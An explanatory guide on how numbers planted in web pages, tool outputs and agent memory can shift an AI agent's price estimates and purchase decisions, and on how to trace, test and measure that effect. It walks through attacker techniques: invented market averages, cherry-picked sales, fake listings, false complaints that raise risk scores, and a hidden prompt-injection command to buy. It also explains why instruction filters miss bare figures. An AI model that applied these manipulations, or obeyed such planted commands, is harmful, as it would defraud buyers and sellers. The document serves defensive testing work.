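# Numbers planted in web pages and tool outputs: how they can shift an AI agent's decisions, and how to test for and limit the effect

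## How a number on a page can influence an agent

An AI agent is a language model that reads content, calls tools and takes actions towards a user's goal. People use agents to shop, compare suppliers, negotiate, score applications and set prices. Most of these jobs end in a number or a choice that depends on one, and the agent arrives at that number partly from figures other people wrote, such as a price on a product page, a risk score from a database or an earlier rating saved in a file. A seller who wants the agent to pay more, or an applicant who wants a higher score, may be able to put a figure where the agent will read it. A planted number is a figure placed this way without any instruction to the agent.

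### From the page to the answer

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It can't open a web page on its own, so a program around the model does that, running in a loop. The program first gives the model the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a web search, a page reader or a payment form. The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of text in a fixed format containing the name of a tool and its inputs. After a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text so far and gives all of it back to the model. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of rounds, until the model writes a final answer or takes the action that ends the task. All the text the model has at a given moment is its context.

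Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a refurbished laptop if the price is fair. The agent searches and opens a seller's page, and the page's text goes into its context. The text includes a price of $700, a stated average market price of $800, a series number, a battery capacity, a star rating, and a delivery charge. Only some of these figures are relevant to what the laptop is worth.

The model processes relevant and irrelevant numbers together. It writes its output in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token from the whole context. When it writes down a fair price for a laptop, every figure in the context is therefore an input. Training teaches the model to give most of them very little weight for any particular question, and the weight on the battery capacity may well be zero in practice, but nothing in the design guarantees this.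 Developers label tool outputs so that the model can tell a web page from a user's request, but the labels are part of the same sequence as everything else, and how well the model follows them also depends on training. The agent's own words stay in the context too, so if it writes early on that such laptops sell for about $1,000, that guess is still an input ten steps later.

### Anchoring in people

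Psychologists have studied a similar effect in human judgement, called anchoring, for half a century. In anchoring, a person's estimate shifts towards a number they saw beforehand. In the standard demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), subjects watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They were asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked to estimate the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

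The number can come from a person's own partial calculation. Tversky and Kahneman also gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and the other saw the same factors in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 for the first group and 512 for the second, while the correct answer is 40,320. They thought the students multiplied the first few factors, got a larger or smaller partial result, and then did not adjust it enough. An agent can use a calculator for the multiplication, but it often has no such tool for judging what something is worth, and its own first guess could then influence its answer in the same way.

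One weakness of the wheel is that 10 and 65 are arbitrary, so it is hard to tell whether 20 points is a lot. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, dealt with this by first putting their questions to a calibration group, who saw no anchors at all. They then took the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers as the low and high anchors, that is, the values with 15% and 85% of the unprompted answers below them. Both anchors were therefore numbers that some people would have come up with unaided, and the experimenters could express any later estimate as a position among the unprompted ones. On the length of the Mississippi River, the calibration group's median was 800 miles. After the low anchor the median was 300 miles, and after the high one it was 1,500. (Dividing the gap between the two estimates by the gap between the two anchors gives the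 anchoring index, on which 0 means no pull and 1 means that the estimate moved as far as the number.)

In 2014 the first Many Labs project, in which laboratories in several countries jointly repeated well-known experiments, replicated this version of the effect. The experimenters asked about 5,000 people four such questions and again found clear anchoring. In a difference that matters for planted numbers, they told people that the true value was above or below the anchor instead of asking them to compare the two, so the anchor was part of a true statement about the quantity.

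Experience and warnings offer people little protection against anchoring. *Anchoring effect*, a review chapter by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which trial judges with more than 15 years' experience on average read a rape case along with a sentencing demand. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered 12 months, even though the demand came from a computer science student in the role of prosecutor. In other experiments in the chapter, researchers told people beforehand about the distortion and its direction, but their estimates still shifted.

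It is less clear why this happens. The oldest explanation is that people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. If so, people with less time should end up closer to the anchor, but Röseler, Incerti and colleagues could not confirm this in four studies with 898 participants (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, 2025). Mussweiler and colleagues prefer the explanation that asking whether a textbook costs more than $7,000 makes people think of expensive textbooks, which then influence their estimate. A third explanation is that people take the number as a hint, since someone who asks a question normally mentions a figure for a reason. This can't explain the effect of a number that people have just watched a wheel produce. It does apply fairly naturally to a language model, because the people who wrote its training text usually mentioned figures for a reason. But none of these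 explanations has to be true of a model, and the human experiments are most useful as a list of things to test. Experiments on language models have found shifts for some estimates and none for others.

### Numbers that nobody asks about

In the wheel experiment, people had to think about the number because the experimenter asked them to compare it with the answer. Product pages seldom require a comparison with the numbers they contain, such as those in product names or stock codes, so experiments without a comparison are more informative about agents.

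*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) reports five studies of this kind. In one, people copied out either five pages of numbers between 4421 and 4579 or five pages of words, and then estimated how many students at the University of Virginia would get cancer within the next 40 years. The people who had copied numbers gave higher estimates. Wilson and colleagues say the effect occurs only if people give the number enough attention, and copying five pages of numbers takes a lot of attention.

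Critcher and Gilovich (2008), in *Incidental environmental anchors*, reported that a number could shift people's estimates merely by being in their surroundings. In their second study, 207 people read about a new smartphone and estimated what share of its sales would be in the United States. The phone was called the P97 for half of them and the P17 for the other half. The mean estimate was 58.1% for the P97 and 51.9% for the P17, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations.

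The effect did not replicate in a larger study. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the experiment with 6,826 people, about 33 times as many as the original, and got average estimates of 49.87% for the P97 and 48.98% for the P17. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The original experimenters had used paper because they worried that the number keys on a keyboard might interfere, so Klein and colleagues used paper at 11 of their sites. The difference there was 0.26 percentage points, in the opposite direction to the original effect. Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, used the same basic method in three studies of price estimates. They found no significant effect of numbers in the surroundings, but a robust effect of numbers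 that people had to compare with the answer. They concluded that anchoring probably requires people to think explicitly about the anchor.

A few results still point the other way. The blog Replication Index estimated a 76% risk that a significant result in this literature is a false positive, but it singled out one study as strong. That study covered 1,477 sales at a classic car auction and found that the price of one car had a small effect on the price of the next. However, bidders had just watched the earlier price go up, so it was not just a background number.

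*Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2026) reports that a street address influenced the judgements of 563 judges. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Bizarre Effects of Anchoring* (2021) describes what is evidently the same experiment, then with 526 judges, who had to set a fine for a roadhouse that had broken a noise ordinance. Half of them read about "Roadhouse 58" and half about "Roadhouse 11,866", each named after its street address. Because the number was in the defendant's name, it was much more prominent than a line in an address block, unlike the passing number that failed for the smartphone. The median fines were $1,000 for Roadhouse 58 and $1,683 for Roadhouse 11,866.

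The two-thirds increase in the fine is modest relative to the gap between the numbers. The addresses differ by 11,808 and the fines by $683, or about 6 cents per unit, whereas the wheel of fortune moved estimates by 36% of the gap. The statistical evidence is also thin (p = .04). Seven judges fined Roadhouse 11,866 exactly $11,866, which suggests that at least a few of them thought about the number explicitly. The phone's number was also part of a name, but it had no effect on nearly 7,000 people, so prominence alone can't explain the difference. The Roadhouse number may have had an effect partly because a fine has no natural scale and no ceiling at 100, and because 11,866 is a possible fine in dollars. On balance, the human evidence supports a strong effect from numbers that people have to think about in connection with the answer, and a weak or absent effect from numbers that are only nearby.

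How this carries over to an agent is an open question. A person can walk past a sign without reading it, but a model processes every token of a page. Testers therefore can't assume that an unobtrusive number is harmless, though processing a number doesn't mean the agent is influenced by it.

### Irrelevant, false and selected numbers

Whether an agent is mistaken to shift towards a number depends on what a careful reader could learn from that number, and this varies among planted numbers.

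An irrelevant number carries no information about the quantity being estimated. If a seller freely chooses to call a laptop "Series 1400", an agent that weighs the evidence correctly will value it as if the name were blank. Any shift towards 1,400 because of the name is a bias, and a seller who picks the name to cause that shift is exploiting it. Real series numbers sometimes rise with price, so a tester who wants an irrelevant number should draw it at random.

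A false relevant number would be good evidence if it were true. The seller's line about an average market price of $800 may be pure invention, but the agent can't see that from the page. Say the agent would otherwise have put the laptop's value at $600, give or take $80, and believes that figures of this sort are typically off by $60. The standard rule for combining two uncertain estimates (with normally distributed errors) is then

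new estimate = 600 + w × (800 − 600), where w = 80² / (80² + 60²) = 0.64.

The result is $728, so the $700 asking price, which looked too high before, now looks fair. The arithmetic is correct, but the problem is the $60 error, which is a belief about how far to trust whoever wrote the line. A reasoner who remembers that sellers have a motive to exaggerate will use a larger error and adjust the estimate less. But as long as some sellers are honest, the right weight to give the line isn't zero, so a liar can still gain something.

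The two cases can be hard to tell apart, as an experiment on house prices shows. In the 1987 study, described by Mussweiler and colleagues, Northcraft and Neale gave real-estate agents a ten-page booklet about a property. It included a listing price either above or below the appraised value, for example $83,900 or $65,900, and agents who saw a higher price gave higher valuations. Psychologists classify this as anchoring. The experimenters had made up the prices, but listing prices normally carry information about what a house is worth, so some of the shift is what a sensible person would do with a relevant number that was false. We can't determine how much from this result alone.

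True numbers can also mislead if someone chooses which ones to show. Suppose ten similar laptops sold last month for $480, $510, $540, $560, $570, $580, $600, $680, $720 and $760. The mean is $600. If a page lists only the three highest as "recent sales", their mean is $720, and an agent that checks each one against the sales records will find all three correct. If the agent takes them for a fair sample, $700 will again look like a reasonable price. The agent doesn't know how the seller picked these sales, and it can't find out by checking the figures on the page.

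So a model free of anchoring would ignore the series number but could still overpay because of the invented average or the hand-picked sales. Removing the bias and protecting the agent are therefore separate tasks. A tester who sees an estimate move after a false market price has also not yet shown that the model is biased.

### How this differs from prompt injection

In prompt injection, the better-known attack on agents, the model obeys text in retrieved content as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. The seller on the laptop page could attempt prompt injection by hiding a sentence that orders shopping agents to buy the laptop whatever the price. An agent that obeyed would be pursuing the seller's goal instead of its user's. If the seller instead plants a number, by writing that the average market price is $800, the agent may conclude that $700 is fair. It is still trying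 to get its user a fair price, but it has misjudged what is fair.

A filter that looks for commands in web pages might catch the hidden sentence. It would miss the other sentence, which contains no command and has the same form as an honest seller's statement of a true average. Removing all such statements would leave the agent with nothing to judge prices by. One sentence can also combine the two attacks. A line that tells the agent to use $800 as the market price in its calculation contains both a figure and an instruction, and if the agent complies because of the instruction, the attack is prompt injection. A test of planted numbers therefore has to exclude such wording, or it will measure obedience to instructions along with the influence of the figure.

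## Tracing the numbers behind a decision and who can write them

Before testing an agent for planted numbers, the tester has to find out which numbers its decision depends on and who could have put them there. To do this, the tester writes down the decision rule, lists every number it uses, traces each number to its source, and records who can change it and what that would take.

Suppose an agent is buying 200 office chairs for a company. It estimates the fair price of a chair and accepts a quote of up to 1.1 times that estimate. Given honest figures, the agent estimates $150, so it accepts quotes up to $165. That limit is its decision threshold, the value at which its action changes. The company has also told it to reject any supplier whose risk score, which the agent gets from a credit-checking tool, is above 60 out of 100.

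Many agents have no rule this explicit. If the developer only told the agent to buy at a fair price, a tester can find the threshold by raising the quote in small steps, keeping everything else the same, until the agent starts to refuse. The agent's answers may differ between runs, so each quote needs several runs. The threshold is then roughly the quote that the agent accepts half the time.

### Listing the numbers and their writers

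Most numbers enter the chair decision through the agent's estimate. The model computes that estimate from its whole context, so the list of numbers to trace should come from logs of real runs rather than the developer's idea of what the agent reads. The tester copies the context at the moment the agent writes its estimate and marks every figure in it, including figures in images, figures written out as words and the agent's own earlier guesses. The list will be long and will include figures such as a 60-month warranty. The human experiments suggest that a number like that has little effect, so it makes sense to test the prices first, but it's too early to rule out the others.

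The next step is to trace each number back to a person or company that could have chosen it. Naming the marketplace tool isn't enough, because a tool that works correctly can still pass on whatever strangers typed into it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates trusted from untrusted data field by field. In an email, for example, the mail service supplies the sender's address, while the sender writes the subject and body. A marketplace calculates its own average price, but from prices that sellers entered, so the trace should continue to the sellers.

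| Number | Who can write it | Cost of changing it | When a change affects the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote | The seller | A higher quote risks the sale, and a lower one reduces the profit | Always, since it is the price the company pays |
| Reference price, such as a crossed-out list price | The seller | Almost nothing | When the quote is near the ceiling |
| Marketplace average | Any seller on the marketplace, including rivals; the operator | One false listing or many, depending on how many the average covers | When the quote is near the ceiling |
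| Prices mentioned in reviews | Reviewers, and sellers or rivals posing as reviewers | An account, perhaps a purchase | When the quote is near the ceiling |
| Supplier risk score | The tool provider; also reviewers or rivals, if the score takes complaints into account | Nothing for the provider, a false complaint for the others | When the score is near 60 |
| Figures in memory | Whoever wrote the page or message that the agent saved them from | One earlier contact with the agent | When the quote is near the ceiling, in every later purchase that uses the figure |

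The seller writes both the quote and the reference price but has to honor only the quote. The seller can show a crossed-out price of $250 as easily as one of $180, so the reference price is a more attractive place to plant a number.

The more listings a marketplace average covers, the harder it is to change. Suppose there are 20 listings at $150 each, and a rival adds one at $50 for chairs it doesn't intend to deliver. The average falls to $145.24. An agent that uses this figure as its estimate will accept at most $159.76, so it will refuse an honest seller's quote of $160. With 200 listings, the same false listing lowers the average by only 50 cents. The tester should therefore record how many listings an average covers, as well as who runs the marketplace.

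A figure in the agent's memory may be the hardest to trace, because it can look like the agent's own knowledge by the time the agent uses it. If the agent noted last month that such chairs cost about $190, the tester has to find the page or message that the note came from. A developer can make this easier by saving the source with each value, which also serves as a defence.

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) roughly rank how easily an outsider can alter what an agent's tools return. They consider it easiest when the agent finds third-party tools through their descriptions or searches a document collection that accepts user contributions. They consider it harder with web search, because the attacker must first get a page ranked, and hardest in closed systems that call only fixed services.

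An attacker may not need to control much of what the agent reads. Zhan and colleagues had agents check factual claims against ten retrieved passages and replaced some of the passages with false ones. Without false passages, the agents were wrong 7.9% of the time. With one false passage, they were wrong on 40.2% of the claims on which they gave a verdict. Three false passages raised this to 55.8%, and five to only 57.9%. The models, including GPT-4o, dated from about 2024 and were judging whether claims were true, so the percentages don't carry over to price estimates. Still, they are a reason not to dismiss a source because it supplies only one figure among many.

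This tracing resembles source-sink analysis, a method from security engineering. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines a source as a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the chair example, every figure a stranger can write is a source, and placing the purchase order is the sink.

### When a shift changes the decision

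A shift in the estimate changes whether the agent buys only if it moves the ceiling past the quote. The agent accepts a quote when its estimate is at least the quote divided by 1.1. For a quote of $140, the estimate must be at least $127.27. The honest estimate of $150 is already above that, so the agent would have bought the chairs without an inflated list price. For a quote of $220, the estimate must reach $200, a third more than the honest one. For a quote of $172, it must reach $156.36, only $6.36 above the honest one. If the page shows a crossed-out price of $250, the estimate has to move just over 6% of the way towards it to reach that level.

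Cases near the threshold are probably more common than they would be by chance. The seller chooses both the quote and the reference price, and a seller who can guess the rule will quote slightly above the ceiling. Small shifts matter even more if the agent negotiates, because each extra dollar in the estimate raises the ceiling by $1.10 per chair, or $220 for the whole order.

The risk score has its own threshold. A supplier that scores 35 remains acceptable if someone pushes the score up to 50, but for a supplier at 58, three points are enough for the agent to reject it. A rival who wants to exclude that supplier can therefore ignore the price estimate altogether. (If the agent also takes the score into account when it judges what the chairs are worth, the score belongs among the inputs to the estimate too.)

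The quote needs separate treatment, because it can influence the ceiling that the agent compares it with. Suppose the agent reads a quote *q* before it makes its estimate, and the estimate then moves a fraction *a* of the way from $150 to *q*. The agent accepts when

q ≤ 1.1 × (150 + a × (q − 150)).

As long as *a* is below 10/11, this is the same as

q ≤ 165 × (1 − a) / (1 − 1.1a).

With no pull (*a* = 0), the highest acceptable quote is $165, as intended. It rises to $169.23 at *a* = 0.2 and $183.33 at *a* = 0.5, and the latter would cost the company an extra $3,667 for 200 chairs. Once *a* reaches 10/11, there is no highest acceptable quote, because the ceiling rises at least as fast as the quote. These values of *a* are only illustrations, and a tester would have to measure the real one. The written decision rule should state whether the agent makes its estimate before or after reading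 the quote, because what looks like a fixed 10% margin can be much looser if the agent sees the quote first.

### What "AI Agent Traps" says about anchoring

In *AI Agent Traps* (2026), Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide content designed to manipulate visiting agents into six classes. One class consists of commands hidden in a page's code, and another includes false entries in an agent's memory. Anchoring and framing (the effect of presentation on judgement) come under "semantic manipulation", in which the attacker corrupts the agent's reasoning through the information it reads, without an overt command. Their example is an attacker who uses phrases that only seem objective, such as "the industry-standard solution".

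Franklin and colleagues discuss anchoring in one sentence, writing that an initial, "even arbitrary", piece of information skews a model's later judgements. They cite Lou and Sun's *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) as evidence. Lou and Sun put different versions of 62 questions from a forecasting game to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, asking each version 30 times. Every version had the same first hint, and two versions added a number, low in one and high in the other. In their main comparison, the answers differed in the same direction as the added numbers in 151 of 162 cases.

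This is good evidence that the models used the numbers, but weak evidence about how they treat arbitrary ones. For a question about Tesla's share price, the low and high numbers were the previous Tuesday's lowest and highest prices, $326.00 and $343.55. For a question about the temperature in Ottawa, they were two people's predictions, which Lou and Sun class as expert opinions. A careful forecaster would also give such figures some weight. Lou and Sun label eight of the questions "irrelevant", but the label refers to the first hint, which was the same in every version. In their example, which asks how many upvotes a post will get, that hint is the forum's number of subscribers. The numbers that varied were the lowest and highest upvote counts of the last ten posts, which are highly relevant. The models also received the numbers as hints in a short question, whereas a buying agent comes across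 them somewhere on a long page.

Franklin and colleagues illustrate anchoring with the "Lost in the Middle" effect, in which models use information at the beginning or end of a long text better than information in the middle. That effect concerns position and doesn't show that an estimate moves towards a number.

Franklin and colleagues' evidence on framing is more relevant. They describe two experiments. In the first, Shafiei and colleagues worded logically equivalent maths problems with "more", "less" or "equal", and models' answers moved in the direction of the word. In the second, by Ben-Zion and colleagues, shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories. Text can evidently change what a model answers or buys even when it contains no instruction. However, neither experiment measured how far a figure planted on a page shifts an estimate. Franklin and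 colleagues acknowledge that many of their categories lack standard benchmarks, so the robustness of deployed agents is unknown. Their paper is a good reason to test for planted numbers, but it doesn't include an estimate of how large the effect might be. Some experiments on shopping agents are more direct. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), for example, puts a price on the influence of seller-controlled content.

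### Why instruction filters miss a bare figure

Franklin and colleagues also write that semantic manipulation can evade filters designed to detect overt adversarial prompts. They cite no experiment for this, but it follows for a number on its own, because it contains no overt adversarial prompt to detect.

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* describes a small model meant to label text malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions and benign otherwise, regardless of any other harm the text might do. An earlier version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped that label because it was too broad to be useful. Under the current definition, "Average market price: $240" is benign even if the seller made it up, so a filter that lets it through is working as intended.

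Other defences remove the suspicious part of a text and keep the rest. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests one in which a model rewrites everything as neutral, factual information before the agent reads it. The prompt tells the model to remove commands but preserve numeric data "exactly as-is". The filter in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) learns from examples to delete injected instructions and copy the harmless text faithfully. Both would delete an order to buy the chairs but leave an invented average of $240 in place.

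Rewriting might even help the seller, since removing the sales talk around a false price could make the price more believable. When Zhan and colleagues varied the style of their false passages, a neutral news style misled the agents most often, at 54.8%, compared with 42.4% for a formal style full of citations and 36.9% for rumours. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same happens with prices.

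Telling the agent to ignore instructions in web pages leaves the same gap, because the agent can obey perfectly and still use the $240. Such reminders reduced the success of injected commands from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of tasks that Nguyen and colleagues chose because attacks on them often worked. But a low rate of successful prompt injection is only weak evidence that an agent resists planted numbers.

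Choi and colleagues found a similar gap for another attack that contains no instructions. Against leading agent defences, instruction attacks succeeded 0.0% to 0.7% of the time, while false data posing as trusted data succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. Because that attack relies on forging trusted data rather than on anchoring, the 50.0% figure can't be used to estimate how often a planted number would work.

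A filter would need access to the real average to catch an invented one. OpenAI makes the general point that detecting a well-disguised attack amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Even a reliable lie detector would miss true figures that a seller has selected to mislead. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) reports attacks on medical and cybersecurity tasks that used only statements supported by the source material. When a judge model checked the successful attacks, it both accepted the added statement as supported and failed to identify it as the planted one in 83.1% of the medical cases and 90.9% of the cybersecurity cases. These attacks did not involve prices, but a filter faces the same difficulty when a seller lists only the three most expensive recent sales.

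## Measuring how far a number moves an estimate

Filters are unlikely to catch a planted number, so a tester needs to know how far one would move the agent's estimate. The basic method is to give the agent the same task with and without the number and compare the answers. The result can depend heavily on choices such as where the number appears and how the tester extracts the estimate from the agent's reply, so these need as much care as the comparison itself.

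### Five versions of one page

For the office chairs, the tester takes a page that the agent would normally read and makes five versions of it. One has no added number, and the agent's estimate from that version is the baseline. Two have an irrelevant number in the name of the product series, 300 in one and 100 in the other. The last two give a market price, $300 in one and $100 in the other, and name a trade magazine as the source. The rest of the page stays the same. The tester leaves out the seller's quote for now because the estimate could also move towards it.

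The same two numbers appear in both roles, so the tester can separate the effect of a number itself from the effect of its supposed source. Jhang (2026) used a similar design in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, with figures that came from either a random-number generator or a reliable source.

It can be hard to make a number truly irrelevant. For example, Lin (2026) notes in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that a model may assume the whole market has changed when it reads that a product costs $8 instead of $5. Similarly, an agent may assume that a "Series 300" chair is better than a "Series 100" chair. The tester could add that the supplier assigns series numbers at random, but that draws attention to the number, which real pages seldom do. A better check is to repeat the test with the number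 somewhere else, such as in a warehouse code, and see whether the result holds.

The two values should be plausible prices. Jacowitz and Kahneman took theirs from the spread of answers in a group that saw no anchor. This works less well for a model, because its repeated answers often lie close together even when it is wrong. The tester can instead use the market prices of cheap and expensive chairs.

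Each run has to start in a fresh session, or numbers from earlier versions will still be in the agent's context. One run per version isn't enough. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that comparing single answers to different prompts mixes the effect of the wording with random variation. If the chair estimates vary between runs with a standard deviation of $10, the difference between one run with the high number and one with the low number has a standard deviation of about $14, even when neither number has any effect. With 20 runs of each, the standard error of the difference between the averages is about $3.

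Lin suggests between 5 and 100 runs, or as many as it takes to reach a precision chosen beforehand. Repeated runs are needed even with the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks its next token) set to 0, since answers can still vary for technical reasons. The tester should also check that no program between the agent and the model saves and reuses answers, because copies of an earlier answer add no information.

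### Calculating the shift

Suppose the agent's average estimate is $150 on the page with no added number, $190 when the magazine's price is $300, and $130 when it is $100. The anchoring index is

(estimate after high number − estimate after low number) / (high number − low number) = (190 − 130) / (300 − 100) = 0.30.

On average, each extra dollar in the magazine's price adds 30 cents to the agent's estimate. Because the index has no unit, the tester can compare results for chairs with results for desks or laptops.

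The one-sided shift compares one of the estimates with the baseline:

(estimate after the number − baseline) / (number − baseline).

For the high number this is (190 − 150) / (300 − 150) = 0.27, and for the low one it is (130 − 150) / (100 − 150) = 0.40. A seller who wants a higher price will plant only high numbers, so 0.27 is the more useful figure for that threat. Comparing estimates with the baseline can also reveal an effect that the index doesn't measure. If the agent estimated $170 after both numbers, the index would be 0, but the company would be willing to pay $20 more than the baseline, perhaps because any mention of a trade magazine makes the chair seem better.

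Researchers who study advice call this ratio the "weight of advice". Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, note that it can be negative or above 1, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the original estimate. If the magazine's price is $155 and the estimate happens to rise by $2, the shift is 0.40. If the price is $300, the same $2 rise gives a shift of 0.01. To reduce this instability, they fitted a single weight to many rounds, so that rounds with a larger gap between estimate and advice counted for more.

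When the numbers span orders of magnitude, a logarithmic index is more informative:

[ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)].

For the chairs, the logarithmic index is ln(190/130) / ln(300/100) = 0.35, so tripling the magazine's price multiplies the estimate by 3^0.35, or about 1.46. This is close to the ordinary index of 0.30, but the two can differ widely. Suppose an agent estimates the yearly cost of a computing service at $10,000 after reading the number $1,000, and at $40,000 after reading $1,000,000. The ordinary index is 0.03, which looks negligible even though the estimate has quadrupled. The logarithmic index is 0.20. The logarithmic form requires all the values to be positive, and the tester should choose between the two forms before seeing the results.

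The tester also calculates the index for the irrelevant numbers. If the agent estimates $152 for Series 300 and $148 for Series 100, that index is 4/200 = 0.02. Subtracting it from the index for the reliable source gives what Jhang calls "source selectivity", which is 0.28 here. High selectivity means that the agent gives the source's figure more weight than an arbitrary one. Such an agent can still be easy to deceive, because a seller can falsely attribute a price to a trade magazine.

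### From the estimate to the purchase

The agent accepts quotes up to 1.1 times its estimate, so the planted $300 raises its ceiling from $165 to $209. If the seller quotes $180, the agent now accepts a price it would otherwise have refused. The 200 chairs then cost $36,000, which is $6,000 more than at the fair price of $150. If the seller quotes $160, the agent accepts and pays the same amount with or without the planted number. The planted $100 lowers the ceiling to $143, so the agent refuses even the fair price.

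Sellers can also work out which number to plant. In a model by Liu and Sinchaisri, an adviser who knows how much weight the advice will get picks the number that brings the final decision to the adviser's target. The agent needs an estimate of $163.64 to accept a quote of $180. If it always moves 0.27 of the way to a planted number, a claimed market price of about $201 is enough, and it looks more believable than $300. But the 0.27 came from a test with $300, and the agent may move a different fraction of the way to a smaller number, so the tester should try several values.

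These examples assume the agent gives its average estimate every time. If its estimates instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $10, it will refuse the $160 quote in about a third of runs on the page with no added number, because its estimate will be below $145.45. With the planted $300 it will hardly ever refuse, so the number does affect decisions at $160. At $180, the planted number raises the acceptance rate from about 9% to over 99%. A useful test report therefore gives acceptance rates at several quotes as well as the average shift.

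The average can also hide how the shift happens. An index of 0.30 could mean that the estimate moves 30% of the way to the number in every run, or that the agent copies the number in 30% of runs and ignores it in the rest. After reading $300, the agent in the first case would accept a quote of $180 nearly every time. In the second case it would accept that quote in only about 30% of runs, but in those runs it would also accept a quote of $300. A plot of the individual estimates shows which is happening.

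### How far a reasonable reader would move

To judge whether an index of 0.30 indicates bias, the tester needs to know how far the estimate would have moved if the agent had weighed the evidence correctly. The benchmark is the precision-weighted average, the rule from the laptop example. Suppose the prior estimate for a chair is $150 with a standard deviation of $20, and the magazine's prices have a standard deviation of $40 around the true value. The weight on the source is then 20² / (20² + 40²) = 0.2, and the new estimate is 150 + 0.2 × (300 − 150) = $180. The agent's estimate was $190, so it moved $40 instead of $30, or 1.33 times as far as the benchmark. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) uses the same kind of ratio for a model's confidence in its answers, and reports that opposing advice changed that confidence 2.58 times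 as much as the benchmark.

In the chair example, the excess accounts for little of the loss. A reader who estimates $180 from the benchmark has a ceiling of $198, so they would also accept the quote of $180. The company would therefore lose the same $6,000 with an unbiased agent that trusted the magazine's price. The extra $10 in the estimate changes the decision only for quotes above $198 and up to $209.

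An irrelevant number should get a weight of 0, however uncertain the reader is. But a reader who knows nothing about a quantity should move their estimate nearly all the way to a credible source's number. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found indices close to 1 for invented quantities and points out that using the only number available may be rational. A tester therefore shouldn't count every high index as a failure.

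The benchmark depends on the two standard deviations, and the tester has to justify them. The spread of the agent's answers between runs is a poor measure of its uncertainty, since a model can answer $150 every time and still be wrong. The tester can measure it more accurately by having the agent estimate the prices of many products whose real prices are known, without any planted numbers, and calculating how far off it usually is. The tester can check the magazine's past figures the same way. If the magazine's standard deviation were $20 instead of $40, the weight would be 0.5 and the reasonable estimate $225, so the agent that seemed to overreact at $190 would have moved too little.

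The formula also assumes that the source is honest. Its weight stays at 0.2 even when the figure is strange, but a claim of $300 for a $150 chair should make a reader suspicious. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes a different benchmark for statements about probabilities, in which the source is right with some probability and otherwise uninformative. A reader who gives a source a 70% chance of being right should move their estimate by 0.7 points for each one-point change in the stated probability. If later evidence clearly contradicts the statement, the reader should largely disregard it.

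The same idea works for prices. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the magazine is honest, with the errors above, and a 20% chance that someone has invented the figure, with any value from $100 to $500 equally likely. An honest source would very rarely report $300, so the reader should then put the chance of honesty at only about 5%, and the reasonable estimate is about $151.50. A claimed price of $200 is less suspicious and raises the estimate to about $159. The smaller lie therefore moves a sceptical reader more, which is another reason to test several values. By this benchmark, the agent's $190 is a serious overreaction. The sceptical benchmark suits planted numbers better because a stranger may have written the price on the page.

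### One experiment, 2,430 results

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much the anchoring index can depend on the design of the test. Vaccaro measured anchoring in nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families, using five estimation questions. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, gave the model a human-like persona, offered it an incentive or did neither. The anchor was at one of three distances and was delivered in one of three ways (comparative, embedded or incidental). The analysis either included or excluded outliers. Together, these choices give 9 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 2,430 versions of the experiment, each with its own anchoring index.

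The indices ranged from below 0, where the estimate moves away from the number, to above 1, where it moves further than the number does. Vaccaro gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range in people. A researcher could pick defensible versions from this set and conclude that models anchor much as people do, that they don't anchor, or that their estimates move away from the number. Agreement between several models can also be misleading. There are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine, and a reader who sees only the chosen three can't tell whether the other six gave different results.

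For planted numbers, the most interesting comparison would be between the three delivery methods. Their names suggest that in one the model had to compare its answer with the number, in another the number was part of the task, and in the third it appeared in passing. The third is closest to a figure on a product page, and the human experiments suggest that it should have the weakest effect. But Vaccaro published the indices for all three methods as one curve, so the paper doesn't show whether that holds for models. The data are public, so someone could do the comparison.

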